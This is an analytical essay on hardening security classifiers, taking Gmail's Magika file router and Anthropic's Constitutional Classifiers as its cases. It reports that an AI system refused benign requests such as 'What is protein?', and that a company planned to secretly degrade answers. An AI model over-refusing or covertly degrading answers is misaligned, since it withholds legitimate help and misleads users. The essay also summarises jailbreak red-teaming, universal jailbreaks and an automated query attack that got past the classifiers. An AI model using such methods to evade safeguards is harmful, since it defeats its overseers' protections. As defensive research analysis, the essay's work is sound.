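Someone who obtains the key and the private model can mount a white-box attack as before. An attacker without them can still query the system and learn from its answers, which Nasr and colleagues report worked better than a transfer attack, though Gmail might notice the many queries this requires. An attacker can also make large random changes without knowing the key, but still has to keep the file working and get it to an unsuitable scanner.

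Relying on a secret key is better than hiding how the whole system works. The defender can publish the method, let others test it and keep only the key secret, as in ordinary encryption. But this key would be harder to replace than most, because the network was trained on bytes scrambled with it. Google would have to retrain the network to change the key.

Using AES also doesn't make the classifier as secure as AES encryption. One round is far weaker than the full cipher, and the network's answers could reveal patterns that full encryption would hide. The 20% figure is best treated as provisional, because Nasr and colleagues tested their own design and many earlier defences looked strong until other researchers designed attacks for them.

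Even so, the defence is easy to justify because it adds almost no delay, has only a modest effect on accuracy and removes the advantage an attacker gets from downloading the exact model that Gmail uses.

### Hardening the classifiers around a language model

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are an example of a company repeatedly hardening the same part of a defence. The main threat is a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting harmful answers to nearly all questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues invited outsiders to try to break the prototype, a practice called red-teaming, and offered up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

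No submission answered all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model, but the version tested refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The later version increased computing costs by 23.7% and refused an additional 0.38% of conversations. That was about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and the increase was not statistically significant.

Anthropic then held a public demonstration in February 2025, with 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of attempts. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants eventually did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was in some ways easier for attackers than normal conditions, because they received automated feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

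The original input classifier read only the question and the output classifier read only the answer, so an attacker could disguise an answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. In the next generation, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads both together. They then put classifiers that use less compute in front of it to reduce the total compute needed.

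The table compares four versions. A serious flaw is a method that got answers to more than five of eight harmful questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model.

| Defence | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Flaws per thousand attempts | Refusals in ordinary traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
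| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The flaw rate fell with each change, but the counts are too small to establish the ranking. If the final version had been no better than the first, testers would have found about 3.7 serious flaws on average in 198,000 attempts. Assuming flaws appear independently, they would still have found at most one about 12% of the time. The last three versions are even harder to tell apart. The questions, rewards and guarded language models also changed between some of the tests.

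The time successful attackers needed suggests a smaller improvement. Testers found four universal jailbreaks for the first version in the table, taking an average of 27 hours each. The only serious flaw in the final version took 30 hours to find, though that attack could not get the model to answer all eight questions. Hardening may have made success less common without greatly increasing the work of the most capable attackers.

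The size of the reduction in false refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the company's later implementation of the old design had a rate of 0.073%, so the drop from that version was about a third. The two intermediate versions had lower rates than the final one.

The saving in computation is much clearer. The original classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the language model, while the new ones add about 1%. This makes it practical to check all traffic and leaves resources for protecting other parts of the system.

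An exchange classifier has more information because it reads both sides of a conversation. But it also reads more text that the attacker controls, which may make it easier to fool. McKenzie and colleagues used an output classifier that saw only the answer, because text that fooled their input classifier might also fool any later classifier that read the question. Anthropic's results suggest that the extra information was worth having against the attacks its classifier faced.

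### Independent tests of the language-model defences

Outside experts have repeatedly broken these defences. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with a small and a large classifier, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic also reports that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found universal jailbreaks in its safeguards, and that it then improved the safeguards.

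UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports the strongest independent result, an automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers that produced a universal jailbreak for about $330 and 660,000 queries. The price doesn't include the months of research needed to develop the attack. Even with AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it.

The developers also used accounts that the company would not ban, whereas an ordinary customer could hardly send so many suspicious queries without being noticed. UK AISI describes the defence by how it performed in the 2025 demonstration, so the same attack might do better or worse against the latest version.

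This test also helps identify the dominant component. UK AISI used a basic, existing method to overcome the language model's own refusals, and found this much easier than defeating the classifiers. The classifiers therefore accounted for most of the attacker's work, and making them twice as hard to defeat would add more effort than doing the same for the model's safety training. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues hardened Magika because they considered it the easiest component to attack. The reasons differ because Magika is a router, while the classifiers are gates in a chain.

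Other tests cover newer models but provide less evidence about individual components. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports tests of two Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of the attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked, while attacks that adjusted to the model's answers caused most of the failures. Because the requests covered ten categories of harm, the results reflect the models' safety training as well as any classifiers.

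Breaches are hard to count when the parties disagree about what a breach is. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that someone claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release in June 2026, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. In its evaluation of the later Fable 5.1, the company reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which leaves open whether anyone found a less serious one.

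Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks. The model's classifiers therefore still block some harmless requests, although fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. When a missed attack could do more harm, a defender may have to accept more false alarms even if the classifier has improved.

### Depending less on the classifier

A defender can also change the system so that one classifier's mistake does less damage. For example, Gmail could send a file to several scanners whenever Magika classifies its type with low confidence. An attacker would then have to cause a wrong classification with high confidence, because a low-confidence one would no longer keep the file from the right scanner.

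The amount of extra scanning depends on how many files are uncertain. If each file normally goes to one scanner and Gmail sent 3% of them to five instead, the number of scans would rise by 12%. The 3% matches Google's figure for files that Magika could not identify. False alarms would probably rise too, because more scanners could wrongly flag each uncertain file.

This change would work well with the secret key, because an attacker without a copy of the model has less control over whether a modified file gets a confident wrong label. Suppose the hardened router sends 20% of an attacker's files to the wrong scanner, and Magika is uncertain about half of those. With the miss rates from the earlier router example, sending the uncertain files to several scanners, including the right one, would reduce the share of the attacker's files that get through from 22% to 13.5%.

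Gmail could also send a random 1% of files to every scanner. This would seldom stop any given misrouted file. But if an attacker sent 100 misrouted malicious files and the right scanner detected 95% of the ones it received, Gmail would have about a 60% chance of catching at least one. It could then look for others like it. With ten scanners, the random checks would add 9% to the number of scans.

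Anthropic explains in its June 2026 evaluation of Fable 5 that when the classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. This reduces the harm from false alarms because innocent users still get an answer, so the company can set a stricter threshold without refusing as many people.

Switching flagged requests to a weaker model doesn't reduce the harm from an attack that the classifier misses, because the attacker still reaches the stronger model. Innocent users may also lose out when they get a weaker answer, and stricter filters can make absurd mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch soon after launch.

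The same article describes a dispute over whether users should know about such a switch. Anthropic had planned to secretly reduce the quality of Fable's answers to some requests about developing advanced language models. After strong criticism, it decided to switch those users openly to Opus 4.8. Hiding a safeguard's decision can deprive attackers of useful feedback, and McKenzie and colleagues recommend doing so for refusals, but secretly giving worse answers also misleads honest users.

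Another option is to find attacks after the conversation. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system, in use since June 2026, in which Claude assesses each conversation after answering and marks suspicious ones for review, without blocking anything. On Fable 5, it found 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

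A 1% false-positive rate would be high for a classifier that refuses requests, but it may be acceptable for one that only selects conversations for closer review. The 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't count attacks that both missed. The same model that answered the question also classifies the conversation, so a disguise that worked the first time may work again.

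UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations. A query attack can require hundreds of thousands of attempts, so the pattern may be obvious even if no single message is. This monitoring protects a classifier in a way that better training cannot, because it may catch the attacker before they find an input that works. It is less useful against a transfer attack, which sends few messages to the real system.

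### Whether attackers just move elsewhere

Hardening Magika helps only until another way past Gmail's scanner becomes easier than attacking Magika. The secret key adds very little protection to the whole system if deceiving the PDF scanner or sending a link takes only slightly more work than the original attack on Magika, but it could add a great deal if every other method takes months.

Nasr and colleagues showed that Magika became harder to attack using the public model, but they did not measure those alternatives, so they could not establish that Magika stopped being the weakest component. It might still be the weakest, because an attacker can make more changes than the researchers tested. Or it might never have been the weakest, in which case attackers already using an easier route would have no reason to change their methods.

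Testers could distinguish these cases by attacking all of Gmail before and after the change, with the same time and resources. Suppose they needed two days before the change, by attacking Magika, and three days afterwards, by attacking the PDF scanner. The hardening would have gained one day, even if attacking the new Magika would take a month. If they still attacked Magika and needed three weeks, the gain would be 19 days.

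The Constitutional Classifiers tests provide some evidence that attackers change course. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants mainly exploited the scoring. Some rewrote a harmful question until it was nearly harmless, while others obtained very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected details. The researchers concluded that the weakest component was their method of evaluation. Exploiting the scoring would not help real attackers, but it shows how readily people look for an easier way to reach their goal.

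Some participants also benefited from a flaw outside the classifiers. The output classifier correctly detected harmful text, but a software error let the system send up to 128 more tokens before stopping. One submission looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers discovered the error. A more accurate classifier would not have helped, because the existing one had already flagged the text.

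### Why a higher cost may still be worthwhile

Hardening can be useful even if capable attackers eventually succeed. Davies (2025), a researcher at UK AISI, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. His team broke every system it tested. But someone acting on impulse might give up after an hour, and a longer attack gives the company more chances to notice.

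UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) gives a similar account of UK AISI's results. These sources do not independently confirm each other, and Davies also helped write both *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* and the McKenzie paper. Much of the public evidence about the best-defended models therefore comes from a small group of researchers.

Partial protection can also matter when an attacker needs many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project that requires several steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each of ten steps, and the chances are independent, the probability of getting all ten is only 0.6%. This understates the risk if partial answers are useful, or if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, since a method that worked for one step would probably work for the others.

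The main weakness of the argument that hardening helps by making attacks harder is that an attacker may have to do the extra work only once. Someone who has prepared an attack on Magika for one file format, for example, can reuse it on any number of files. Whether hardening gives lasting protection therefore depends on how quickly the defender can find and fix each vulnerability.

Suppose a persistent attacker starts work on a new method as soon as the defender repairs the last one, and each repair takes a week. If a new method takes 7 hours to develop, the attacker will have a working one about 96% of the time. Increasing the development time from 10 minutes to 7 hours would hardly affect this attacker, although it might discourage many others. If each method takes 90 days, the attacker will have a working one only about 7% of the time.

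This calculation assumes that a repair forces the attacker to start again. UK AISI warns that its automated attack is a general method for finding jailbreaks, so blocking one jailbreak may not stop it from finding another. Developing the method took months, but using it again could take far less time. To keep the attacker's effort high, a defender would have to interfere with the search, for example by detecting the repeated queries and closing the accounts that send them.
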